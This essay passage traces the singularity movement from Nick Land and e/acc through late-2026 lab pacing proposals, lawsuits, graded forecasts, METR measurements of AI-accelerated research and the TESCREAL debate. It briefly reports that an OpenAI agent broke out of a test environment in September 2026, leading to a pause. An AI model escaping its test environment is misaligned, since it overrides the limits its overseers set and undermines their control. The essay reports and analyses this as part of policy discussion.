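Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick in England, developed an idea of the singularity that owed little to Good or the Extropians. His 1994 text "Meltdown", which drew on French philosophy and cyberpunk fiction, describes a "technocapital singularity" that captures the Earth. Land saw markets and machines as a single process in which trade pays for better technology, which speeds up trade, and the process keeps accelerating whatever people want. He placed this feedback loop in capitalism as a whole rather than in an intelligent machine, as Good had. He thought nothing human would survive the process, and he welcomed it.

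His phrase returned in 2022 with *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, an online movement whose name mocks effective altruism. One of its founders posted as "Beff Jezos". Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. In their statement of principles, the founders claim that physics favors forms of life and intelligence that capture and use more energy, and that people should therefore speed up technology and markets on the way to a technocapital singularity. They express no particular loyalty to biological life.

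The physics is disputed, but the argument would fail even if the physics were correct. A tendency in nature isn't a reason to promote it, just as the spread of a disease isn't a reason to help it spread. The founders also claimed that nobody can stop the acceleration, which would make campaigning for it unnecessary. In practice, they were campaigning against people who wanted to slow AI down.

The investor Marc Andreessen gave these ideas a much larger audience in October 2023 with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He took the "techno-capital machine" from Land and the law of accelerating returns from Kurzweil, and called for deliberate acceleration to keep the upward spiral going forever. But he reversed Land's conclusion, arguing that the machine serves people and may be the most pro-human thing there is. The only reason he gave for thinking the process would stop short of the outcome Land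 predicted was his confidence that people would remain in charge.

Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the ideas he said had demoralized society, and called any preventable death that results from slowing AI a form of murder. Max More had made a similar argument in reply to Bill Joy. Andreessen's argument depends on numbers he didn't give. About 60 million people die each year. If AI prevented all those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would cost 60 million lives. But if the delay lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, it would save more lives than that on average, counting only the eight billion people now alive. The delay therefore makes sense to someone who thinks careful work could cut the risk from 20 percent to 15, but not to someone who thinks the risk is zero.

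Andreessen also questioned his opponents' motives. Fisher and Severini quote him dividing AI pessimists into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists", such as chief executives who want regulation to keep out new competitors. Some executives may well want that, but Andreessen had an interest of his own, because his firm invests in the startups that such rules would burden. His firm has been more flexible than his manifesto. In 2024 it invested in Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by Ilya Sutskever that had no product and promised to build nothing except a safe superintelligence.

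Two weeks after the manifesto appeared, Karpf argued in *Silicon Valley is the Church of Moore's Law* (2023) that faith in technological acceleration is the most essential part of Silicon Valley's ideology, more so than libertarianism. That helps explain how Andreessen could borrow from both Kurzweil and Land. But the safety branch also expects AI to accelerate, and wants to slow it down for that reason.

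### Words and conduct in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he called for AI development to slow down but rejected a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026). He proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

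The delay may do much less for safety. Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model somewhat underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and improvements found in those six weeks can presumably go into the model when training starts. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because a company can lose valuable time against its rivals without slowing the whole field.

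Anthropic made a smaller-sounding promise that could matter more. It said it would wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if the company did this throughout a takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait comes before each machine starts work on the next one in Good's loop, so the delays can add up over several generations.

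Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up in the six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving researchers from improving its models to safety work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the company is still racing toward superintelligence and only sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do what he considers right. Anthropic more clearly accepted such a loss in 2022. It had a working version of Claude that summer but held it back for more testing, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known company in the field.

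A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that all the leading laboratories accept limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that keeping people in control was a reason both to build AI and to limit it. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they wrote they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

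They suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word or piece of a word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity is precise and takes little computing to measure, but it misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which can make a model much better at writing software without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A laboratory could therefore stay under the limit while its models became far more capable.

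Constantin notes that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty. Altman's later remarks left some confusion about who should be in charge. Stanciuc reports that Altman wants the laboratories to agree on limits, while Sanders reports that he wants governments to impose them. Governments could punish a company that broke the rules, but its competitors could not. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, was unimpressed that Altman worried about progress his own company was driving. But a shared limit would address a real problem, because a company that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one.

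In 2025, however, Brockman and his wife had joined Andreessen's firm in backing Leading the Future, a political group that opposed strict state regulation of AI and started with more than $100 million in commitments. He may have since changed his mind, or he may object to state laws but not to national or voluntary limits.

In September, OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models after one of its AI agents broke out of a test environment. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", Constantin reports, but it has not said how large that cost was. It also had a legal reason to stop, because Florida asked a court that month to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that a company spokesman mentioned the pause after Florida's filing.

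Leaders' statements have also become a legal risk. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that on November 12 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models. The complaint cites warnings by Amodei and Musk that AI could destroy civilization. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on California's law against unfair business practices, and that the practices it calls unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. Altman had called the AI revolution "unstoppable" in 2021, and the plaintiffs object that no other industry may treat developing unsafe products "as inevitable".

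No court has ruled on the claims. The warnings don't prove that the technology is dangerous, but they make it hard for the companies to say that they saw no danger. An executive who dismissed the warnings as exaggeration would have to explain that to investors, and one who stood by them would help the plaintiffs. Anthropic might avoid both problems by arguing, as Amodei does in his essay, that the right choices can make the risks very small. The court would then have to consider whether Anthropic has made those choices, and the plaintiffs say that none of the companies can prevent its systems from causing catastrophic harm.

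## How the movement's forecasts compare with events

By December 2026, several of the movement's deadlines had passed and others were only a few years away. The table lists the main forecasts that included a date, quoting the forecaster where the wording is short enough.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Due | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1962 | A machine that starts an intelligence explosion | 1978 | Missed |
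| Good | 1965 | More likely than not, "within the twentieth century, an ultraintelligent machine will be built" | 2000 | Missed |
| Moravec | 1988 | Supercomputers match the brain's computing power | 2010 | Came true early |
| Moravec | 1988 | Personal computers match it | About 2030 | Came true early |
| Moravec | 1993 | Robots have most human abilities | 2030–2040 | Open |
| Vinge | 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | 2005–2030 | Open |
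| Yudkowsky | 1998 | The relevant technologies "intersect in and about 2025" | About 2025 | No singularity by then |
| Yudkowsky | 1998 | Nothing "recognizably mortal, much less human, in our Solar System" | 2050 | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | A self-improving AI (a target, not a forecast) | 2010, preferably 2005 | Missed |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | A $4,000 computer matches the brain's computing power | 2019 | Missed |
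| Kurzweil | 2002 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | "A profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" | 2045 | Open |

Computer hardware improved faster than Moravec predicted. Supercomputers passed his figure of ten trillion calculations a second by 2002, and a $700 graphics card for video games passed it in 2017. But The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an amateur catalogue, counts his 2010 date as a failure because no machine then had general humanlike abilities. Computing power alone was not enough to produce them.

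Vinge's essay also contains an earlier deadline. He predicted that the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023. This forecast is almost impossible to check, because a laboratory could own enough computers to create such an intelligence without knowing how to do it.

Yudkowsky also gave no single clear date in his 1998 forecast. He thought one breakthrough might bring the singularity by 2005, found 2025 the easiest date to defend, and called 2050 the absolute latest. He expected brain implants, quantum computing and atomic-scale manufacturing to mature together. By 2025, AI was far more advanced than those three technologies.

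The Extropians also made forecasts that had little to do with AI. In 1995 Drexler, Nick Szabo and five others estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids, but people still have neither.

### Kurzweil's bet with Kapor

In *Bet 1* (2002), Kapor and Kurzweil staked $20,000 on the Turing test and agreed that the money would go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor won and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil won. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets much stricter rules than most Turing tests do.

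1. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews.
2. Each judge then labels every candidate human or machine. The computer must fool at least two judges.
3. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.
4. The computer has to pass both parts by the end of 2029.

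AI systems have already passed easier versions of the Turing test. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a machine and a human at the same time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. They picked GPT-4o, which had no such instructions, 21 percent of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. A short test evidently measures how well a system imitates a person at least as much as it measures intelligence.

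In a Finnish experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The researchers had expected Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder.

Longer conversations may favor the judges. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) removed the time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. But they used GPT-4, which was already an old model, so their result is weak evidence about what a current model could do in two hours.

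Under the ranking rule, a computer that the judges can't tell from the people would, ties aside, finish in the top two of four only half the time, so even a perfect imitator could easily fail a trial. The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't specify how to combine them. Such details are left to a committee of three, with one member for each bettor and one neutral member. By September 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of a pass at 85 percent (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020).

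### Grading Kurzweil

According to Wikipedia (2018), Kurzweil graded his own 108 predictions for 2009 and counted 89 as entirely correct and another 13 as "essentially correct", or 94 percent in total. He called three partially correct and two about ten years early. The last was wrong, but he said it had been tongue in cheek.

Other graders gave Kurzweil much lower scores. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to assess the predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and their verdicts split roughly evenly between right and wrong. In 2020, volunteers judged more than half of the book's predictions for 2019 clearly wrong. In *futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu gives Kurzweil an accuracy of 7 percent. These scores don't all cover the same predictions, so differences in grading explain only part of the gap.

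Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how graders treat predictions that came true late. Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it would probably come true within a few years of 2009. In 1990, for example, he predicted that telephones would translate between languages in the early 2000s. Phones could do this passably by the mid-2010s, so a generous grader would give him credit for the idea, while a strict one would mark the date wrong. The strict grader has the better case here, because Kurzweil claimed to have found a law for predicting when things will happen.

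Luu also accuses Kurzweil of optimistically rounding up the facts and of assuming that exponential progress must continue. That assumption would help explain why his predictions for 2019 did worse than those for 2009, since an error in a growth rate compounds. A forecaster who expects a technology to double every 12 months, when it actually doubles every 18, will overestimate it about tenfold after ten years and about a hundredfold after twenty.

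### Do forecasters expect AI just before they die?

Critics have often suspected forecasters of wishful thinking. The AI researcher Pattie Maes once collected public predictions of mind uploading and found that each forecaster expected it to arrive when they were about seventy, just in time to escape death. Kevin Kelly of Wired named this pattern the Maes-Garreau law. Nobody kept Maes's data, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*.

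*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the law on predictions of human-level AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to one date, taking the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range. For 55 of these predictions, he and Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster would live.

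Only 12 of the 55 dates, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around it, about 17 percent would have fallen that close by chance. Using another method, AI Impacts found a correlation of only −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait, whereas the law implies that older people should expect AI markedly sooner. These tests don't rule out the same pattern in predictions about uploading, the technology that might actually save someone's life.

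Armstrong and Sotala found that people tend to predict AI about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they labeled expert, 21 put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. By their midpoint method, Vinge put AI 24 years away, and Good, in 1962, put it 16 years away. Kurzweil is a partial exception because he has kept to 2029 as the wait has shrunk from 27 years to three.

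Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts forecast no differently from non-experts, but this conclusion rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public data had no column for expertise. They had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

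When Armstrong regrouped the forecasters by field, people working specifically on AGI predicted a wait of 10 to 25 years in 54 percent of cases, futurists in 47 percent, and other AI researchers in 27 percent. The movement drew heavily on the first two groups. Their optimism probably comes partly from self-selection, since someone who expects AGI in a century has little reason to work on it now.

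### What the machines can do

Recent evidence supports the movement's claims about capability much better than the early dates it forecast. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model can complete it half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

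Those tasks have answers that a computer can check. METR also asked models to design tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at these tasks as well, and within a year the best test designs went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

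Ordinary office work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecast task lengths are 33 times those observed at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. This is strong evidence against extrapolating the chart to all work, but not against METR's measurements.

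The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a large rise in thirteen months, but the agent still fell short on more than half the projects.

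AI has gone furthest in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of computation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proof in "The Mathocalypse". An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis in 2012 to distinguish *insight* from *grind*. People can forecast grind, such as steady improvements in chips, but they can't forecast when an insight will come. Developers have since found a way to produce some insights through grind, because years of predictable work on larger models led to machines that have mathematical insights.

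No current system meets Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, but Vinge's deadline of 2030 no longer looks absurd.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The most direct evidence about Good's loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic opened its internal data to METR and let it interview staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup. A year of work would therefore produce what used to take between sixteen months and three years.

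Runaway acceleration would take more than one doubling of speed, because each generation would have to raise the speed again by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty that Hanson and Kitchen had pointed out. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

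METR has also tried to measure the effect directly. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which METR randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The result only compares one AI model with another, on a single task with a checkable answer.

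People still play a large part in AI development. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. But the AI Futures Project now expects an intelligence explosion to start in 2027, according to *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026).

That is a forecast about AI timelines, and most earlier ones that have come due were wrong. Unlike Good and Vinge, however, it has measurements of the process it describes. Recent errors have also included underestimates. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

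### Jobs and output

The economy shows no sudden transformation. Vinge expected the approach of the singularity to bring "*true* technological unemployment", with productive work left to an ever smaller elite. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026. Fortune reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. By comparison, American employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimated that construction employment linked to data centers was 319,000 jobs above trend.

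Layoffs are an incomplete measure because companies can also use AI to avoid hiring. Hiring had stalled by November, and the number of people on payrolls fell by 6,000, though one month's figure could have many causes.

The world economy grew by roughly 3 percent a year in the mid-2020s. At that rate it doubles in about 23 years, the same as Hanson's average doubling time for the last few centuries. His disappointing version of the singularity, with output doubling every two years, would require growth of 41 percent a year. In the United States, output per hour rose by roughly 2 to 3 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, at most a little above its long-run average.

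These figures are strong evidence against claims that the singularity has already arrived, such as Altman's remark of July 2026, which Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) disputes. They are much weaker evidence about whether one is coming. Good and Vinge expected the great changes to come after a machine surpassed people, and Amodei has explained why even such a machine would take years to transform medicine. But if the acceleration is smooth, some of it should appear in output fairly soon.

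### The price of a brain

Kurzweil's formula for computing power gives 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second for $1,000 in 2025. That January, Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for video games, at $1,999. By Nvidia's figures, the card does about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ ordinary calculations a second, or up to 3.35 × 10¹⁵ of the much less precise kind that neural networks can use.

| Kind of calculation | Per second for $1,000 | Shortfall | Behind the formula | Price of one brain, at 10¹⁶ |
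|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 960 times | 9 years | $190,000 |
| Low-precision | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 30 times | 4 to 5 years | $6,000 |

The second row is fairer to Kurzweil, because he assumed that computers would switch to less demanding neural-network calculations. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 would nearly halve either shortfall, although the price covers only the card, not the rest of the computer. An error of about five years is quite good for a forecast made 25 years ahead.

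His claim that the doubling time would keep shrinking was less accurate. Measured from his own figure for 2000, ordinary computing power per dollar doubled about every 21 months, but under his formula the doubling time should have fallen from 14 months to 11.

### Success by another route

Kurzweil's plan for getting software from the brain relied on scanners whose resolution he thought was doubling every year, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Brain science is far behind that schedule. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. Even if the largest complete diagram doubled in size every year, it would not cover a human brain until about 2043, and researchers would still have to turn the diagram into a working model.

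In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec wrote that AI programs had imitated some rational thought, which he considered only about a millionth of the problem, and he expected robotics to make the fastest progress on the rest. Instead, machines learned to write software and prove theorems while robots still did housework poorly. Moravec had good grounds to expect this order, because he had long argued that perception and movement are harder for machines than reasoning.

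Good came closest to predicting the machinery when he proposed neural circuitry. He thought designers would first need to understand more about the brain, human thought or both, but they mostly managed without that understanding. They built large networks, trained them to predict text, and then rewarded them for completing tasks.

If a computer passes Kapor's test in 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for the date but much less for his reasoning, because the brain scans he expected to be needed turned out to be unnecessary. He can fairly answer that cheap computing made the training possible, which was his most general claim.

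Self-improvement also looks different from the seed AI that Yudkowsky planned in 2000. Today's models write code and run experiments for companies, which use the results to train a separate successor on enormous numbers of chips. Because this process requires data centers, money and months of training, it is slower than a program editing itself, and outsiders such as METR can measure parts of it.

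## Competing explanations of the movement's influence

Legg, Musk and Altman took superhuman AI seriously years before any machine could do a skilled programmer's work. METR's measurements can't explain why, because they came later. Scholars and critics have proposed other causes, including religious longing, eugenics, the usefulness of calling a technology inevitable, and science fiction.

### The religious reading

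In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued that Moravec's and Kurzweil's popular books follow the same pattern as ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In both, the present world is corrupt and the body is weak, but a new world is coming in which people will have perfected bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expected intelligent machines to create the new world and uploading to replace the body. Geraci also thought such promises helped roboticists win prestige and research money.

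The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn had studied at a Bible college and lost her faith before she read Kurzweil. In *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021), she describes finding in his work many of the hopes she had given up, including resurrection. Fisher and Severini report that she also found strong similarities, and possibly a direct historical link, between the movement and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit. Teilhard believed that evolution was drawing human minds toward a final unity, which he called the Omega Point. His friend Julian Huxley, whose use of the word "transhumanism" Bostrom cites, wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's best-known book.

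Kurzweil has done little to discourage the comparison to religion. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Vinge was warier, and in an afterword to his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* he called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious excitement about the year 2000 was coinciding with what he considered objective evidence of a singularity.

Vinge's distinction is a good defense of the forecast. Warnings about nuclear war also describe a fiery end to history, but people don't generally take this resemblance to religious prophecy as evidence that the bombs don't work. Brennan makes a different defense in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, arguing that atheists have openly sought meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. Brennan is "all for religion" if that is enough to make a community one.

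These replies leave open whether religious longing made the forecast attractive. If it did, believers should keep the forecast even when the predicted dates pass without the event. Good did move his date from 1978 to the end of the century, but Vinge described in advance what people would see if he was wrong, which prophets rarely do. The religious reading fits Kurzweil, who hopes to talk to his dead father again, much better than it fits Legg, who wrote a mostly mathematical thesis about reward.

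### TESCREAL and eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, trace the movement to a much less flattering source. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, describes their 2024 paper as an attempt to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means Goertzel's hope that minds will spread through the universe and transform it. Rationalism refers to the community around Yudkowsky that tries to reason better, and longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

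Their historical argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Eugenicists in the early twentieth century wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children.
2. Huxley promoted transhumanism in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.
3. Modern transhumanists want to improve people through technology. The other six ideologies grew out of transhumanism or the communities around it.
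4. People from those communities founded, funded or inspired the leading AGI companies.
5. The race to build AGI therefore carries on the eugenicists' project, along with prejudices such as ranking people by intelligence.

The fifth step is the weakest. In *Against TESCREALISM*, the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog objects that by this reasoning anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist. A movement's ancestry can suggest where to look for a prejudice without showing that the prejudice survived. The methods also differed importantly, since American states forcibly sterilized more than 60,000 people, whereas the Extropians wanted individuals to choose their own enhancements. Gebru and Torres could answer that private choices can also devalue disabled people, but that would be a criticism of what transhumanists want now, to which Huxley's office is irrelevant.

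Gebru and Torres's more recent evidence is stronger. In a 1996 message to the Extropian list, Bostrom wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur. He apologized in 2023 and repudiated what he had written. The message is direct evidence that such views appeared in the movement, but it doesn't connect them to anyone's decision to build AGI. Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test a system for safety when its purpose is as undefined as AGI's. That argument doesn't depend on any link between transhumanism and eugenics.

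In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) accuses Torres of generalizing from some members of a group to the whole. He complains that Torres uses just two texts by Bostrom to represent transhumanists in one paper. He also has a personal grievance, because Torres, in objecting to "digital eugenics", cited an article Vilaça had co-written. The article considered how to preserve something of human value in silicon if extinction were unavoidable, and Vilaça says it never proposed doing away with biology.

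A common complaint about the acronym TESCREAL is that it groups enemies together. Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, wants to speed it up. Torres replies in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* that the two men want nearly the same future. Both hope that conscious, superintelligent beings will spread through the universe, and Yudkowsky asks only that people first learn how to give those beings human values. Torres attributes the hostility between them to "the narcissism of small differences".

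Brennan partly agrees with Torres, noting that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both expect AI to determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and equal laws. But Brennan objects that Torres too often assumes that anyone who accepts one of the seven ideologies accepts them all. An effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Globaia, which has published a simplified digest of the paper, similarly cautions that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

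The difference between Yudkowsky and Verdon is what matters for explaining the AI race. A belief they share can't by itself explain why some people are trying to build superintelligence as fast as they can while others campaign to stop them, though it could explain why both groups think the subject is so important.

Torres also overstates some claims. One is that nobody can explain the race to build AGI without all seven ideologies. Goertzel published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, years after he had helped to spread the term AGI, so his influence doesn't show that cosmism mattered. Another claim is that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. Torres offered no survey to support this, and neither did a reader who guessed that the true figure was 5 to 10 percent of adults there and less than 20 percent of people at technology companies.

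Torres now counts people as part of the movement only if they want to create a posthuman species. This answers the complaint about effective altruists who don't want that, but it also makes it true by definition that the movement's members share this goal. Critics would still have to show how many of the people running AI companies fit the definition.

### Belief in inevitability

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, focus more on how people justify the ideas than on where the ideas came from. They call people who expect AGI to transform society *transformationalists* and their opponents *skeptics*, and they divide each group by how certain its members claim to be.

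| | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | The transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil, Altman, Suleyman) | It is likely, if present trends continue and superintelligence is possible (Bostrom) |
| Skeptics | Nobody can usefully predict technology so far ahead (the philosopher Margaret Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu) | Prediction is possible, but the transformationalists use the wrong model (Modis) |

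One view is that everyone in this argument has to take a position on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead people can predict technology, and whether new ideas will keep arriving faster than new obstacles. A strong transformationalist has to be sure of all three answers. Even someone who gives each answer an independent 80 percent chance of being right should put the chance that all three are right at only 51 percent.

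Fisher and Severini think the weak form depends on the strong one more than its supporters realize. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about timing and relied instead on surveys of experts, from which he concluded that human-level machine intelligence was likely by mid-century. But only 31 percent of the people invited to the more recent survey responded, and about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters. People who attend a conference on AGI already take the idea seriously. Fisher and Severini argue that the surveys probably reflected the movement's own assumptions, which Bostrom then took as expert opinion.

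The survey data partly test this selection effect. Bostrom and his co-author, Vincent Müller, also polled the hundred most-cited AI researchers, of whom 29 replied. Their median date for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050, while people from the AGI conferences said 2040. Selection therefore seems to have made the forecast about ten years earlier, but Bostrom's mid-century conclusion still just holds without the conference respondents. In 2023, a much larger survey by Katja Grace and colleagues gave a median of 2047, although only about 15 percent of the researchers they contacted took part.

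The researchers could still have absorbed the movement's ideas before anyone polled them. Fisher and Severini believe that such ideas were pervasive among AI researchers at the time. But they also quote Goertzel, who observed in 2007 that "the vast majority" of AI researchers remained deeply skeptical of Kurzweil's outlook. If Goertzel was right, the movement is unlikely to have produced the answers of the most-cited researchers. Asking the respondents for their reasons would have helped settle this.

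Fisher and Severini also say that the three questions have no scientific answers, a claim that was easier to believe in January 2025 than it is now. They quote Acemoglu's argument that "learning from humans will not lead to better than human performance". By the end of 2026, however, AI had proved theorems that human mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and METR was measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. These developments bear on whether ideas can outpace obstacles, though they don't show that a singularity is inevitable.

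Fisher and Severini argue that people who think AGI is certain to arrive have a strong reason to develop it first. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose two companies would both prefer that nobody built AGI, an outcome each values at 0. Building it alone is worth −5 to a company, racing a rival that also builds is worth −10, and holding back while the rival builds is worth −20. If *q* is the chance that the rival will build, then

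value of building = −5(1 − q) − 10q = −5 − 5q

value of holding back = −20q.

Building is the better choice for a company whenever *q*, the chance that the other company builds, is more than one third. If both companies think the chance is lower than that, neither builds. If both think AGI is inevitable, both build, even though their preferences are the same as in the first case. Altman's first proposal to Musk in 2015 followed this reasoning.

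The model applies only to companies that would rather not race to build AGI. A company that expects to profit from AGI whatever its rivals do will build it even if it does not believe AGI is inevitable. So the argument explains the founding of OpenAI better than it explains Meta's spending.

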